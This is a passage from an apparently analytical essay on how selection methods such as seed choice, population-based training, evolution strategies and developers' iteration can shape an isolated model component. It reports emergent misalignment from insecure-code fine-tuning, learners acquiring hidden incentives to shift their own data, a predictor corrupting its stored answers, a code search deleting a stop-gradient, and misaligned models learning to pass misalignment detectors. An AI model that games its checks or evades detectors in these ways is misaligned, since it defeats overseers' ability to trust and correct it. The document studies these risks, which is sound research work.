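Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied a case that closely resembles that of the developer with the saved copies of $a$. Earlier researchers had found that a language model fine-tuned to write insecure code can also become harmful or deceptive on unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. They then had the models complete 240 sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Another model scored each completion from 0 to 10 for alignment, and these scores were not used in the training loss.

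The researchers saved copies of the open models throughout fine-tuning and chose the latest copy whose alignment score was not statistically significantly worse than that of the same model trained on secure code. In the seven combinations of model and random seed that showed the effect, the chosen copies had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-coding skill. For the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, the chosen copy came from step 8 of 40. The researchers had no access to intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so they reduced its learning rate to 0.03 times the default. This shrank the alignment gap between the insecure and secure versions from 2.38 points to 0.56, while the model kept 97.7% of its task performance.

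An objective that was not used in training had therefore greatly affected the finished model. The size of the effect is less certain, because the same benchmark was used both to choose the copies and to measure the result. When Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

Early stopping can only select a model that training has produced. In the medical experiment, models fine-tuned on reckless medical advice became misaligned early, and no saved copy combined at least 90% of the medical skill with a normal alignment score. Stopping early therefore could not preserve the skill without the misalignment.

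*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that tuning made little difference. In its experiments, which included a 32-billion-parameter model trained on risky financial advice, misalignment generally rose as the loss on the training task fell, and changing the learning schedule did not meaningfully alter this pattern. The largest gap between schedules also shrank as the researchers scored more answers, so much of it was probably noise. The two papers may be compatible. If every schedule gives roughly the same trade-off between task performance and misalignment, a search can only change where on that trade-off training stops. Stopping early helps when the model learns the useful skill before it becomes misaligned, as happened with insecure code.

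### Choosing among random seeds

A random seed fixes the arbitrary choices in a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Runs that differ only by seed share the same objective, data and hyperparameters, but keeping the run with the best result for B can still change A. Franceschi and colleagues' formulation covers this case. When the inner objective has several equally good minimizers, their definition selects the one with the lowest outer objective, though they point out that ordinary training may end at a different one. Training with many seeds and keeping the best result for B is a crude way to look for the minimizer their definition selects.

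Suppose A trains on one randomly drawn data point at a time, so $a$ never quite settles. Its final value then varies from run to run around 3, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.5. (A constant learning rate of about 0.06 has this effect.) Treating the variation as normal, the expected value of the lowest of $n$ runs is

$$3 - \sigma m_n, \qquad m_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\varphi(x)\,dx,$$

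where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. The number $m_n$ is the expected largest of $n$ such variables, a special case of the integral in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). For 100 runs it is about 2.51, so the lowest $a$ is expected near 1.75. With so few runs below 1, the lowest run is almost always the one with the lowest B loss.

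B's score may also depend on other things, such as B's own random seed or luck in the choice of test examples. Let $\rho$ be the correlation, across runs, between $a$ and B's measured loss. If the two are jointly normal, choosing the run with the lowest loss gives

$$\mathbb{E}[a_{\text{chosen}}] = 3 - \rho\,\sigma\,m_n .$$

| Runs | Expected $a$ with $\rho = 1$ | Expected $a$ with $\rho = 0.5$ | Maximum information in the choice |
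|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 bits |
| 10 | 2.23 | 2.62 | 3.3 bits |
| 100 | 1.75 | 2.37 | 6.6 bits |
| 1,000 | 1.38 | 2.19 | 10.0 bits |

Extra runs quickly lose their value. Going from 10 runs to 100 lowers the expected $a$ by 0.48, and going from 100 to 1,000 lowers it by another 0.37. A weak correlation is very hard to make up for with more runs. With $\rho = 0.5$, getting down to 1.75 would take roughly two million. The same formula applies to any property of A that is correlated with B's score, including properties nobody has measured. These figures are for a single round of selection. (Copying the winners and training them further, as population-based training does, can build on each round's gains.)

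### Selection strength in bits

Choosing one run out of 100 can pass at most $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits of information about B's objective into A. The limit is lower if some runs were more likely to be chosen from the start.

Other measures of selection strength give similar numbers. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) analyses choosing the best of $n$ answers from a language model, and its formulas also apply to training runs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the chosen item's distribution from the ordinary one is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.2 bits for 100 runs. The chosen run would beat a fresh one with probability $n/(n+1)$, here about 99%. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky instead uses the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one obtained. About 1 in 160 ordinary runs has an $a$ of 1.75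 or lower, which gives 7.3 bits.

How far A moves depends on how far apart the candidate results are, as well as on the number of bits used to choose among them. The search over five penalties used at most 2.3 bits and moved $a$ by 2, while the choice among 100 seeds used up to 6.6 bits but moved $a$ by only 1.25, because the seeds' results were closer together.

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, proved a bound that includes both factors. They were studying researchers who run many analyses and report the most interesting one, but the theorem is general enough to cover training runs. If each run varies with standard deviation $\sigma$ and has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, any rule for choosing among the runs shifts the average by at most

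$$\sigma\sqrt{2I},$$

where $I$ is the mutual information between the choice and the runs' values, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For the best of 100 runs, the bound is 1.52, compared with the true shift of 1.25. If the developer instead picks at random from the ten best, $I$ falls to 3.3 bits and the bound to 1.07. If the runs had a standard deviation of only 0.05, even the best of 100 would have an expected $a$ of about 2.87.

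### How much real runs differ

A lucky random seed is easy to mistake for a better model. In an early chart from Karpathy's project, the last improvement the agent kept was a change of seed from 42 to 137, but seed 137 did not help in a later session.

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured how much seed selection inflates test scores on 2,047 tabular data sets. Reporting the best of ten seeds raised the AUROC ranking score by 0.045 on average, but the inflation disappeared once data sets reached 5,000 rows. Roth attributes about 90% of the effect of such selection to noise, though for seeds this figure assumes that no seed is truly better than another. If a tenth of an apparent gain were real, $\rho^2$ would be 0.1 and $\rho$ about 0.32. The best of 100 runs in the one-number system would then have an expected $a$ of 2.60.

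Seeds can matter much more for behaviour that the training data do not determine. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) trained a speech-recognition model with six seeds. Word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings similar to the training data, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings. All the runs began with the same weights, so the seed affected only the order of the data and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. A larger model showed the same pattern less strongly, with ranges of 0.06 and 2.66 points over three seeds. A developer who checked only the first test would therefore see little reason to prefer one of the six models, even though their accuracy on Common Voice differed widely.

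Sometimes runs fall into separate groups, and the normal formula no longer applies. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, randomly reset the last attention layer and the output layer of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with 80 different seeds. They then continued training it on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10% of the data, one group of models scored near 0% because they had not learned the answer format. The other group scored at least 25%, which is what guessing would give. All the models trained from the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored around 25% or above.

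When runs fall into separate groups, selection needs only one run from the rarer group. If $a$ were 1 in 5% of runs and 3 in the rest, ten runs would include at least one with $a = 1$ about 40% of the time, and 100 runs would do so 99.4% of the time. Selecting such a run could then move $a$ from 3 to 1.

Other evidence suggests that most pretraining runs are much more alike than this. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and found highly consistent training with a few outliers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of models trained with different seeds. Larger models diverged and then grew more alike again late in training, but the smallest never did. The models also agreed less on rare words than on common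 ones. Models that are similar on average may therefore still differ greatly in a particular skill, and B's score may depend on such a skill.

Some researchers select among runs on purpose. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) tests searches for models that treat groups of people more equally. Each search trains 10,000 models by resampling the training data or, for one type of model, changing the seed. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) gives a rule for when a company should stop such a search, which is to continue while the expected benefit of one more model exceeds a threshold based on the cost of training it. In the one-number system, the 101st run would lower the expected $a$ by only about 0.002.

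Developers can retest with new seeds to keep seeds from influencing their conclusions. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes an AI research agent whose software first measures how much results vary between seeds. It then reruns the most promising configurations with seeds that weren't used to find them, and credits an improvement only if it clearly exceeds that variation. This filters out gains that came from lucky seeds, but the surviving hyperparameters still depend on the score. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) goes further for training methods that add random noise to protect the privacy of individuals' data. It requires developers to choose the seed at random, even if another would give a better model.

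## Population-based and evolutionary training

Selecting once among finished training runs can improve module A for module B's objective only as much as the best run did by chance. Population-based training selects repeatedly during training. After each comparison, the weaker learners continue from the stronger ones' weights, so small gains for B's objective can accumulate in A. Evolution strategies don't use backpropagation. They change a module's parameters at random, score the results, and move the parameters towards the changes that scored well. Both methods need only the value of B's score, which a stop-gradient leaves unchanged.

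### Copying the winners

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, described a way to tune hyperparameters during training instead of between runs. Their method trains a population of learners in parallel, between 10 and 80 in their experiments. In one common version it repeats four steps:

1. Each learner trains by ordinary gradient descent with its own hyperparameters.
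2. The program scores every learner.
3. A learner in the bottom fifth discards its weights and hyperparameters and copies those of a learner from the top fifth.
4. The program randomly changes the copied hyperparameters, for instance by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2, and training resumes.

At the end, the program returns the learner with the highest score. The score does not have to be differentiable and can differ from the loss that gradient descent reduces. For translation models, selection used BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality that training usually cannot optimize directly. Test-set BLEU was 22.65, compared with 22.30 for a heavily tuned baseline.

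A search over three hyperparameters can move A's weights in at most three independent directions. Copying weights removes that limit, because selection then acts on A directly and keeps any random differences from training that helped the winner. Jaderberg and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on agents in a 3D game environment. Copying weights without adjusting hyperparameters improved somewhat on random search, but doing both worked best.

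They also give a small example in which copying accounts for most of the improvement. The score is $1.2 - (x^2 + y^2)$, which is highest when $x$ and $y$ are both 0, but one learner can reduce only $x$ and the other only $y$. With $x$ and $y$ both starting at 0.9, each learner alone gets stuck at a score of about 0.4. If the weaker learner copies the stronger one every four steps and then slightly changes its direction of training, the pair reaches the maximum of 1.2.

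Suppose ten learners in the one-number system each train A on one random data point at a time, with a learning rate of 0.06. From $a = 3$, a learner that draws a 1 moves to 2.76, and one that draws a 5 moves to 3.24. After every step, the program copies the learner with the lowest B loss to all the others, which is harsher than replacing the bottom fifth but easier to follow. Unless all ten draw a 5, which happens about once in a thousand steps, the winner has drawn a 1, and the distance between $a$ and 1 shrinks by 12%. After 30 steps, $a$ is about 1.04.

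Each of those updates was a gradient step on A's own loss, using A's own data. Selection kept a lineage whose training data were almost all 1s. Its training losses were also low, because each 1 was close to its prediction. Choosing once among ten finished runs gave an expected $a$ of 2.23, and choosing among 1,000 gave 1.38.

The result depends heavily on how often the program selects. If it compares the learners only every ten steps, A's training has time to pull them back towards 3, and the winner settles at about 2. If every learner used A's full data set at each step, with identical settings, all ten would be the same and selection would have no effect.

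Selection can also act on two networks as a unit. A generative adversarial network has a generator, which makes images, and a discriminator, which tries to tell them from real ones. Jaderberg and colleagues trained 45 such pairs and scored each by its generator's images, using a version of the Inception score, which a separate image classifier computes. Winning pairs passed on the weights of both networks, so selection kept or discarded each discriminator according to the quality of its generator's images. No gradient of the Inception score reached either network. The method reached 6.89 on the standard version of the score, which selection had not used, compared with 6.45 for the best baseline. The experiment does not show how much selection changed the discriminators.

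### Evolution strategies

Population-based training relies on gradient descent to produce the differences it selects among. Evolution strategies produce them by adding random noise to the parameters. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, use the estimator

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(\theta + \sigma\epsilon)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\big],$$

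where $F$ is the score, $\theta$ the parameters, $\epsilon$ a list of independent standard normal numbers and $\sigma$ the size of the noise. This is the same score-function estimator as in REINFORCE, with the noise in the parameters instead of the outputs. The program runs the altered system, gets a single number back and multiplies it by the noise.

Let $F(a) = -(a-1)^2$, the negative of B's loss, and let $\sigma$ be 0.1. At $a = 3$, two typical noise values are 1 and −1, so the program tries $a = 3.1$ and $a = 2.9$ and gets scores of −4.41 and −3.61. Multiplying each score by its noise value, averaging and dividing by $\sigma$ gives −4. REINFORCE gave the same value, and training again takes $a$ to 1 on average.

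With a stop-gradient on the connection from A to B, B still receives 3.1 and 2.9 and its scores are the same, but backpropagation through that connection would give a derivative of zero. Evolution strategies would compute the same update even if every connection in the system had a stop-gradient.

The program can protect A by adding no noise to A's parameters, or by leaving B's loss out of the score that multiplies A's noise. Suppose B has its own parameter, $b$, which starts at 0, and B's loss is $(a+b-1)^2$. If the program adds noise only to $b$, then $a$ stays at 3 and $b$ goes to −2. If it adds noise to both, each falls by 1, and training ends at $a = 2$ and $b = -1$.

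The parts of such a system need to exchange very little information. Salimans and colleagues took under 10 minutes to train a simulated humanoid to walk, using 1,440 parallel workers. Each worker could reproduce the noise the others had used, so it only had to send them one number per trial.

### Incentives that a learner does not notice

In the examples so far, the outer loop explicitly scored B's loss. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that the outer loop can also reward something nobody intended. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's data caused by its own behaviour. The change can be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes collisions rarer. But a news recommender meant to predict clicks could raise its accuracy by driving away users who are hard to predict.

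Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. It is pursued if the learner behaves that way. A recommender that gets no information about how its choices affect its future audience may have an incentive to drive users away, but that incentive is hidden. A revealed incentive may still not be pursued, for example because the behaviour is too hard to learn. This makes it difficult to tell which incentives are revealed in a realistic system, so the researchers built two very simple tests.

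In the first, a prediction task, the learner predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so predicting 0 for both minimizes the current expected squared error. But if its prediction for one is above 0.5, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current expected error but removes the other number's variance from the error at the next step. Ordinary gradient descent minimizes only the current error, so it should predict 0. A learner fails to the extent that it predicts more than 0.5.

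The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. Its reward depends on both moves:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperate | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point to the current step's reward but subtracts a full point from the next. Always cooperating therefore earns 0 per step, while always defecting earns −½. The researchers trained the learner with REINFORCE to maximize only the current reward, so it should defect. It fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

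In this test, the desired behavior is defection, because cooperation represents giving something up now to change one's future circumstances, which is how a learner would shift its own data.

### What the populations learned

Without an outer loop, the learners passed both tests, almost never taking the hidden option. When the researchers used population-based training to tune the learning rate, large populations often failed the tests. The outer loop selected learners by the same loss or reward as before, measured at the last step before each comparison, so adding selection was enough to change what they learned.

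Krueger and colleagues tested populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners. As they had expected, failures were more common with larger populations and with shorter intervals between comparisons. A larger population is more likely to contain a learner that cooperates unusually often, and shorter intervals create more chances to copy it.

Populations could fail even when the program compared learners after every step. At that interval, the outer loop's time horizon is no longer than the learner's, so a longer horizon cannot fully explain the failures. The researchers proposed that a correlation between a learner's current and past actions also contributes. A learner that tends to cooperate has probably just cooperated, so it is probably receiving the benefit, and selection copies it.

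In an example adapted from their appendix, five learners are all cooperating and earning 0 when one switches to defecting. It earns ½ once, so another learner copies it, and the copy also earns ½ once. From then on, both defectors earn −½ per step while the three cooperators still earn 0, so selection starts replacing the defectors.

The researchers tested the two explanations with two algorithms that each had only one of the proposed causes. The first replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximize the total reward over an interval. It made learners cooperate only when the interval was longer than one step, as the first explanation predicts.

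The second control was Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action and usually picks the one with the higher estimate. It had no outer loop and counted only the current reward. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½. But a learner that mostly repeats itself mainly receives −½ for defecting after defecting and 0 for cooperating after cooperating. Its estimate for cooperation can then be as high as its estimate for defection, even though cooperating always lowers the current reward by half a point.

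Q-learning failed in 3 of 5 runs, cooperating 80% to 90% of the time, and in 10 of 30 runs in a larger set that included those five. It failed only when the learner began with one artificial memory of defecting after a defection and then started from a cooperative state. Otherwise, it always learned to defect. The result shows that correlation alone can cause this failure, but it is only weak evidence of how often ordinary Q-learning would fail.

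In both tests, the learners influenced only their own future data. In a system with modules A and B, an outer loop that copies B could also favour behaviour by B that changes A to suit B, even if B is trained only on immediate reward.

*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes population-based training as greedy, which can lead to poor performance late in training. Good hand-made schedules keep the learning rate high for much of a run, while greedy selection favours whatever scores best at the next comparison. It might therefore miss a benefit to B that takes many comparisons to appear.

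### The recommender simulation

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender chooses which article to put at the top, and the user clicks on something. Users become more loyal to the service when the top article interests them, and seeing a topic at the top increases their interest in it. The recommender, a small neural network, learns to predict the clicks. The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, with and without selection on accuracy every ten steps. They tuned no hyperparameters, so the outer loop only copied weights.

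With selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user, with or without selection. The researchers had built the simulation so that some change was inevitable, and they wanted to know whether selection would add to it.

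The researchers compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Those under selection caused less change than the others below about 60% accuracy and more change above it. The researchers suggest that only fairly strong learners can pick up on the incentive. This is plausible, but the comparison is hard to interpret because a more uniform audience is easier to predict, which itself raises accuracy. The 60% figure is also specific to this simulation. The pattern held under other settings as long as the user types started out about equally common and the mix of users changed faster than their interests.

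### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. It runs one copy of the environment per learner and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. When a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to the next learner to arrive in that copy, which raises a rival's score instead of its own. Selection therefore no longer favours cooperating.

In both unit tests, context swapping cut the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of learners without an outer loop. It worked less well for the smallest population with a comparison at every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Q-learning with context swapping never ended up mostly cooperating.

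The method failed in the recommender simulation. It had no significant effect on the speed or amount of change when used with population-based training, and it mainly made learning harder when used without such training. This was probably because the audiences diverged, so predictions that suited one copy of the service did not suit the next. The researchers had not expected the method to suit this environment and tested it for completeness.

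Even when context swapping works, it removes the incentive to exert influence but not the influence itself. In the robot example, rotating several copies of B among several copies of A would stop each copy of B from benefiting from the copy of A it had shaped. But each copy of A would still learn from the data that the copies of B produced.

Later work has taken up the idea but has not settled how large the effect is. Treutlein and Hudson offer only a thought experiment. The studies of evolutionary fine-tuning discussed below do not test the effect, because they train on fixed sets of questions that a model's answers cannot change.

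### Gradient descent compared with selection

Trial and error keeps any change that works, even if it works through a path that backpropagation doesn't differentiate through. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* illustrates this with rowhammer, a way of corrupting a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing nearby cells. If a predictor happens to perform a computation that alters the stored answers to match its guesses, its loss falls. But the program's derivatives don't include the effect of one memory cell on another, so gradient descent is as likely to remove that computation as to keep it. Trial and error would keep and improve it, as would numerical differentiation, which changes each parameter slightly and reruns the program. As Salimans and colleagues point out, evolution strategies amount to a randomized form of numerical differentiation.

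The protection is incomplete, since corrupted memory could also corrupt the gradient calculation. But the post argues that such an error would not usually push training toward more reliable versions of the same trick.

The two approaches can also differ when both use the same score. *gradient descent is not just more efficient genetic* describes a network with two identical parts whose combined output becomes useless if they ever differ. A random mutation will almost never change both parts in the same way, so selection preserves them, whereas gradient descent changes them together. The post concludes that a model could use this design to protect part of itself from random mutation but not from gradient descent.

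In a milder version of this, A stores its number twice, as $u$ and $v$, and B's loss is

$$\left(\frac{u+v}{2} - 1\right)^2 + 100\,(u-v)^2 .$$

At $u = v = 3$, the loss is 4 and its derivative with respect to each number is 2. Gradient descent lowers both by the same amount, so the mismatch penalty stays at zero. A mutation that lowers only $u$ by 0.1 raises the loss to about 4.80, so selection rejects it. A mutation that lowers only $u$ by 0.01 reduces the loss to about 3.99, so selection keeps it, and a later mutation can lower $v$ too.

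In *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, Whitelam (2026) analyses an algorithm that makes several mutated copies of one parent and keeps the best of the group, parent included. He shows that when the mutations are very small, the algorithm behaves like gradient descent with clipped steps and added noise, so it follows the gradient on average. This weakens the idea that selection and gradient descent are fundamentally different kinds of search.

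Selection follows the gradient of whatever score the complete system produces, including B's loss if that is part of the score, so evolutionary training does not weaken the case against relying on a stop-gradient. In the one-number system, small mutations and selection on B's loss take $a$ from 3 to 1, in 20 rounds if each round compares $a$, $a + 0.1$ and $a - 0.1$ and keeps the best.

### Evolutionary fine-tuning of language models

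In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models of up to 8 billion parameters using evolution strategies, which researchers had long assumed could not handle models with billions of parameters. For each update, they made 30 copies of the model, added noise to every weight in each copy, scored the copies' complete answers, and moved the original model's weights towards the copies that did best. Each copy always generated its most likely next word, so any difference in score came from the weights.

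Evolution strategies raised one 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, from 10.0% to 60.5%. GRPO, the reward-based method that computes advantages within groups of answers, raised it to 32.5% at best. The gap seems to depend on the model. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) used a newer 4-billion-parameter model on the same task and got 74.5% with GRPO and 75.1% to 78.6% with evolution strategies.

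Qiu and colleagues also trained a model to give short answers, with a reward based only on length. Under GRPO, the model sometimes learned to earn a high reward with short strings of nonsense symbols, unless a strong enough penalty kept it close to its original behaviour. Under evolution strategies, it never did this, even without a penalty. That seems to contradict the argument that trial and error keeps any trick that works. The researchers hypothesize that the results differed because evolution strategies optimize the average score of many slightly different models, and a trick that stops working when the weights change a little earns a poor average. The evidence comes from one model and one task, with four runs per setting.

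Averaging of this kind would not protect A from B. In the one-number system, noise of size $\sigma$ lowers the average score by $\sigma^2$ at every value of $a$, so the best $a$ is still 1.

Hoy and colleagues trained a model on four tasks in turn with each of two methods, evolution strategies and GRPO. The methods reached similar accuracy, but evolution strategies moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO did, in an almost unrelated direction. Even so, accuracy did not drop along the line between the two sets of trained weights.

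Most of the extra movement appears to be a random walk. Many directions in a large model barely affect the score, so nothing pulls the weights back when noise pushes them that way. Hoy and colleagues predict that the squared distance from such drift will be

$$\frac{\alpha^2\, d\, T}{N},$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $d$ the number of parameters, $T$ the number of updates and $N$ the population size. With their learning rate of 0.00075, a population of 30 and 4 billion parameters, this gives a distance of about 87 after 100 updates and 173 after 400. They measured 87.28 and 173.00.

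The drift had side effects. Training on mathematics changed the model's chemistry answers much more with evolution strategies than with GRPO. Over the four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, however, scores rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 with GRPO. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) criticizes Qiu and colleagues' work for relying mainly on one data set and not thoroughly examining how models degrade as training continues.

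If A is among the parameters that receive noise, selection on B's score can therefore move it in the directions that affect that score, while it drifts at random in the others. The drift serves no objective, but it could still damage what A had learned. These comparisons do not show how selection differs from backpropagating through a score, because GRPO also uses only the value of the reward.

Evolution strategies are also beginning to need fewer computing resources. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduces EGGROLL, which builds the noise for each table of weights from two much thinner tables. In the simplest case, a 1,000 by 1,000 table needs only 2,000 random numbers instead of a million. The combined update can still be as complex as an ordinary one because it adds the noise from many trials. According to a formula in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026), this method increases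 the sampling variance for a table of that size by only about 0.4%.

### Evolutionary search over code

Evolutionary methods can also vary programs instead of weights. In evolutionary code search, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the search builds on the highest-scoring ones. The language model's weights can stay fixed throughout.

This matters for isolation if the program is the training code, since a stop-gradient is one operation in that code. Suppose such a search works on the one-number system and scores each version by its final total loss. With the stop-gradient in place, $a$ ends at 3 and the total is 8. Deleting it makes $a$ end at 2 and lowers the total to 6, so the search keeps the deletion. A search that scored versions by A's own loss would reject the same change, because that loss rises from 4 to 5.

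## Developers' choices as a form of optimization

Human developers can optimize a model in the same way as an evolutionary search over training code. They train the model, look at its results, change the architecture, the data or the loss, train it again, and keep the version that does better. This loop is slower than an automatic search and rarely follows a written procedure, but it can also fit one module to another module's objective.

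### How a test result reaches a model that never trained on it

Suppose a developer of the one-number system suspects that some of the 5s in A's data are errors. She removes enough of them to cut their share to a quarter and retrains A. $a$ ends at 2 instead of 3, and B's loss falls from 4 to 1, so she keeps the change. If B's loss had risen, she would have put the 5s back. A still trains only on its own data and its own loss, but the developer chose that data partly on the basis of B's loss.

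According to the machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), developers should ideally keep test data unseen until the end of the analysis. Once developers have seen test results, the models they then build are no longer independent of the test data, even if no test example appears in training.

It also matters whether developers test each change before choosing the next. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) contrasts an experimenter who designs every model before testing any of them with one who tests each model before designing the next. Suppose each change to A's training recipe shifts the final value of $a$ by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation 0.25, and the effects of several changes add up. A developer who plans ten changes in advance, tries each one separately and keeps the one that gives B the lowest loss can expect an $a$ of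 about 2.62. A developer who tries ten changes in sequence, keeping each one that lowers B's loss and undoing the others, can expect about 2.00. Even with 1,000 changes planned in advance, the first developer could expect only 2.19.

Ten keep-or-discard decisions carry at most ten bits of information about B's loss, about the same as one choice among 1,000 candidates. The ten decisions move $a$ further than the single choice does because each new change starts from a recipe that already includes the earlier gains. Population-based training gets the same advantage by copying weights, while the developer gets it by carrying forward code and settings.

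### Testing against a detector and training against it

Matt MacDermott, an AI safety researcher, argued in March 2025 that selecting models with a test is very different from training them to pass it. He was considering misalignment detectors, which are meant to show whether a model pursues something other than what its developers intend. MacDermott pointed out that developers who detect misalignment can throw the model away and try a different training idea. Some people had argued that developers could only stop development, which seems implausible, or train against the detector, which is likely to fail.

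In his example, 10% of the available training ideas produce an aligned model. The test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. For 1,000 candidates, this gives:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Misaligned | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Half of the 180 models that pass are aligned. So if developers try ideas at random until a model passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned, compared with 10% for an untested model.

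MacDermott also assumed that every misaligned model that fails the test has weights very close to those of a misaligned model that passes, which makes the test easy to circumvent. If developers add a penalty for failing the test to the training loss, gradient descent will probably make that small change to the weights, leaving the probability of alignment at 10%. He presented this as an intuition, because the effect of a penalty on the path of training is hard to predict. He compared the situation to someone who wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker and tests people by asking them to translate one sentence. The test works well on strangers stopped in the street, but not if a poster around the corner advertises it, because anyone can look up the translation before arriving.

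The benefit shrinks if aligned models are rare and the test is weak. If only 1% of candidates are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. MacDermott accepted this, but noted that several independent detectors could together be as good as one excellent detector. Two 90% tests with independent errors would raise the 50% in his main example to 90%. It would take seven of the weak tests, also with independent errors, to raise the 1% above 50%.

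### When candidates depend on earlier results

The 50% figure holds only if every new candidate comes from the same pool, whatever the earlier tests showed. MacDermott acknowledged that developers in practice use earlier scores to decide what to try next, and that they usually want the highest score they can get rather than any score above a threshold. He still thought that ordinary development was much closer to random search than gradient descent is.

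How much this matters depends on what developers do with models that fail. If they adjust every failing model until it passes, and the adjustments change only the test result, then all 1,000 candidates pass, 100 of them are aligned, and the probability that a passing model is aligned returns to 10%. If they adjust half of the failures and discard the rest, the probability is 16%. Adjusting every failure would work as well as discarding them all only if about half of the 810 misaligned failures became aligned in the process.

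The disagreement is therefore partly about how many repairs are genuine, which is an empirical question. Developers have an advantage over gradient descent because they cannot easily find a loophole that depends on the weights' exact values. Coarse changes such as a new data mixture or a different loss give them little control over individual weights, as does a search over a few hyperparameters.

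Candidates can also be related without anyone adapting them to the test. One commenter on MacDermott's post expected that either alignment is easy and many ideas work, or it is hard and almost none do. In the extreme version of this view, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first candidate passes, it is still aligned with probability 50%. If the first fails and the second passes, the probability is only 10%, and if the first two fail and the third passes, it is about 1%. Developers who keep testing candidates until one passes will always end up with a model that passed, but on average only 10% of those models will be aligned.

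### When training on a proxy can help

A published reply to MacDermott argued that neither approach is always better. For any way of training, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a model which passes is aligned:

$$\text{odds after passing} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{misaligned})} \times \text{odds before the test}.$$

Training on a proxy for alignment, such as a test score, usually brings the fraction closer to 1, because misaligned models learn to pass too. But it may also raise the odds that a model is aligned before it takes the test. In MacDermott's example, the fraction is 9 and the odds beforehand are 1 to 9, so a model that passes has even odds of being aligned. If training made the test useless, developers would still be better off if it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, but worse off if it raised the share only to 30%.

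The reply argues that the share might rise if developers reward good answers early in training, when a weak model may not be able to fake them. This could shape the model's values before it becomes capable of deception. If those values persist, developers learn little from the later test, but the model is more likely to be aligned. The argument depends on early values being hard to change, which the reply assumes but does not demonstrate.

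The cost of training also matters. At MacDermott's pass rate of 18%, developers would discard between four and five models on average before one passed. In the reply's hypothetical, each training run costs $10 billion, and a company might accept a few failures before abandoning the approach. If the company can afford only one run, the share of models that are aligned before any test matters most.

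The reply recommends that developers with a good proxy and several attempts use the failures to learn which training ideas to drop. Suppose one idea in ten always gives an aligned model and the others never do. An idea that passes MacDermott's test in three runs has a 99% chance of being right if the test's errors are independent between runs. If the test instead makes the same mistake about the same idea every time, the probability stays at 50% after the first pass, because the second and third passes add no information.

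### Evidence from reused benchmarks

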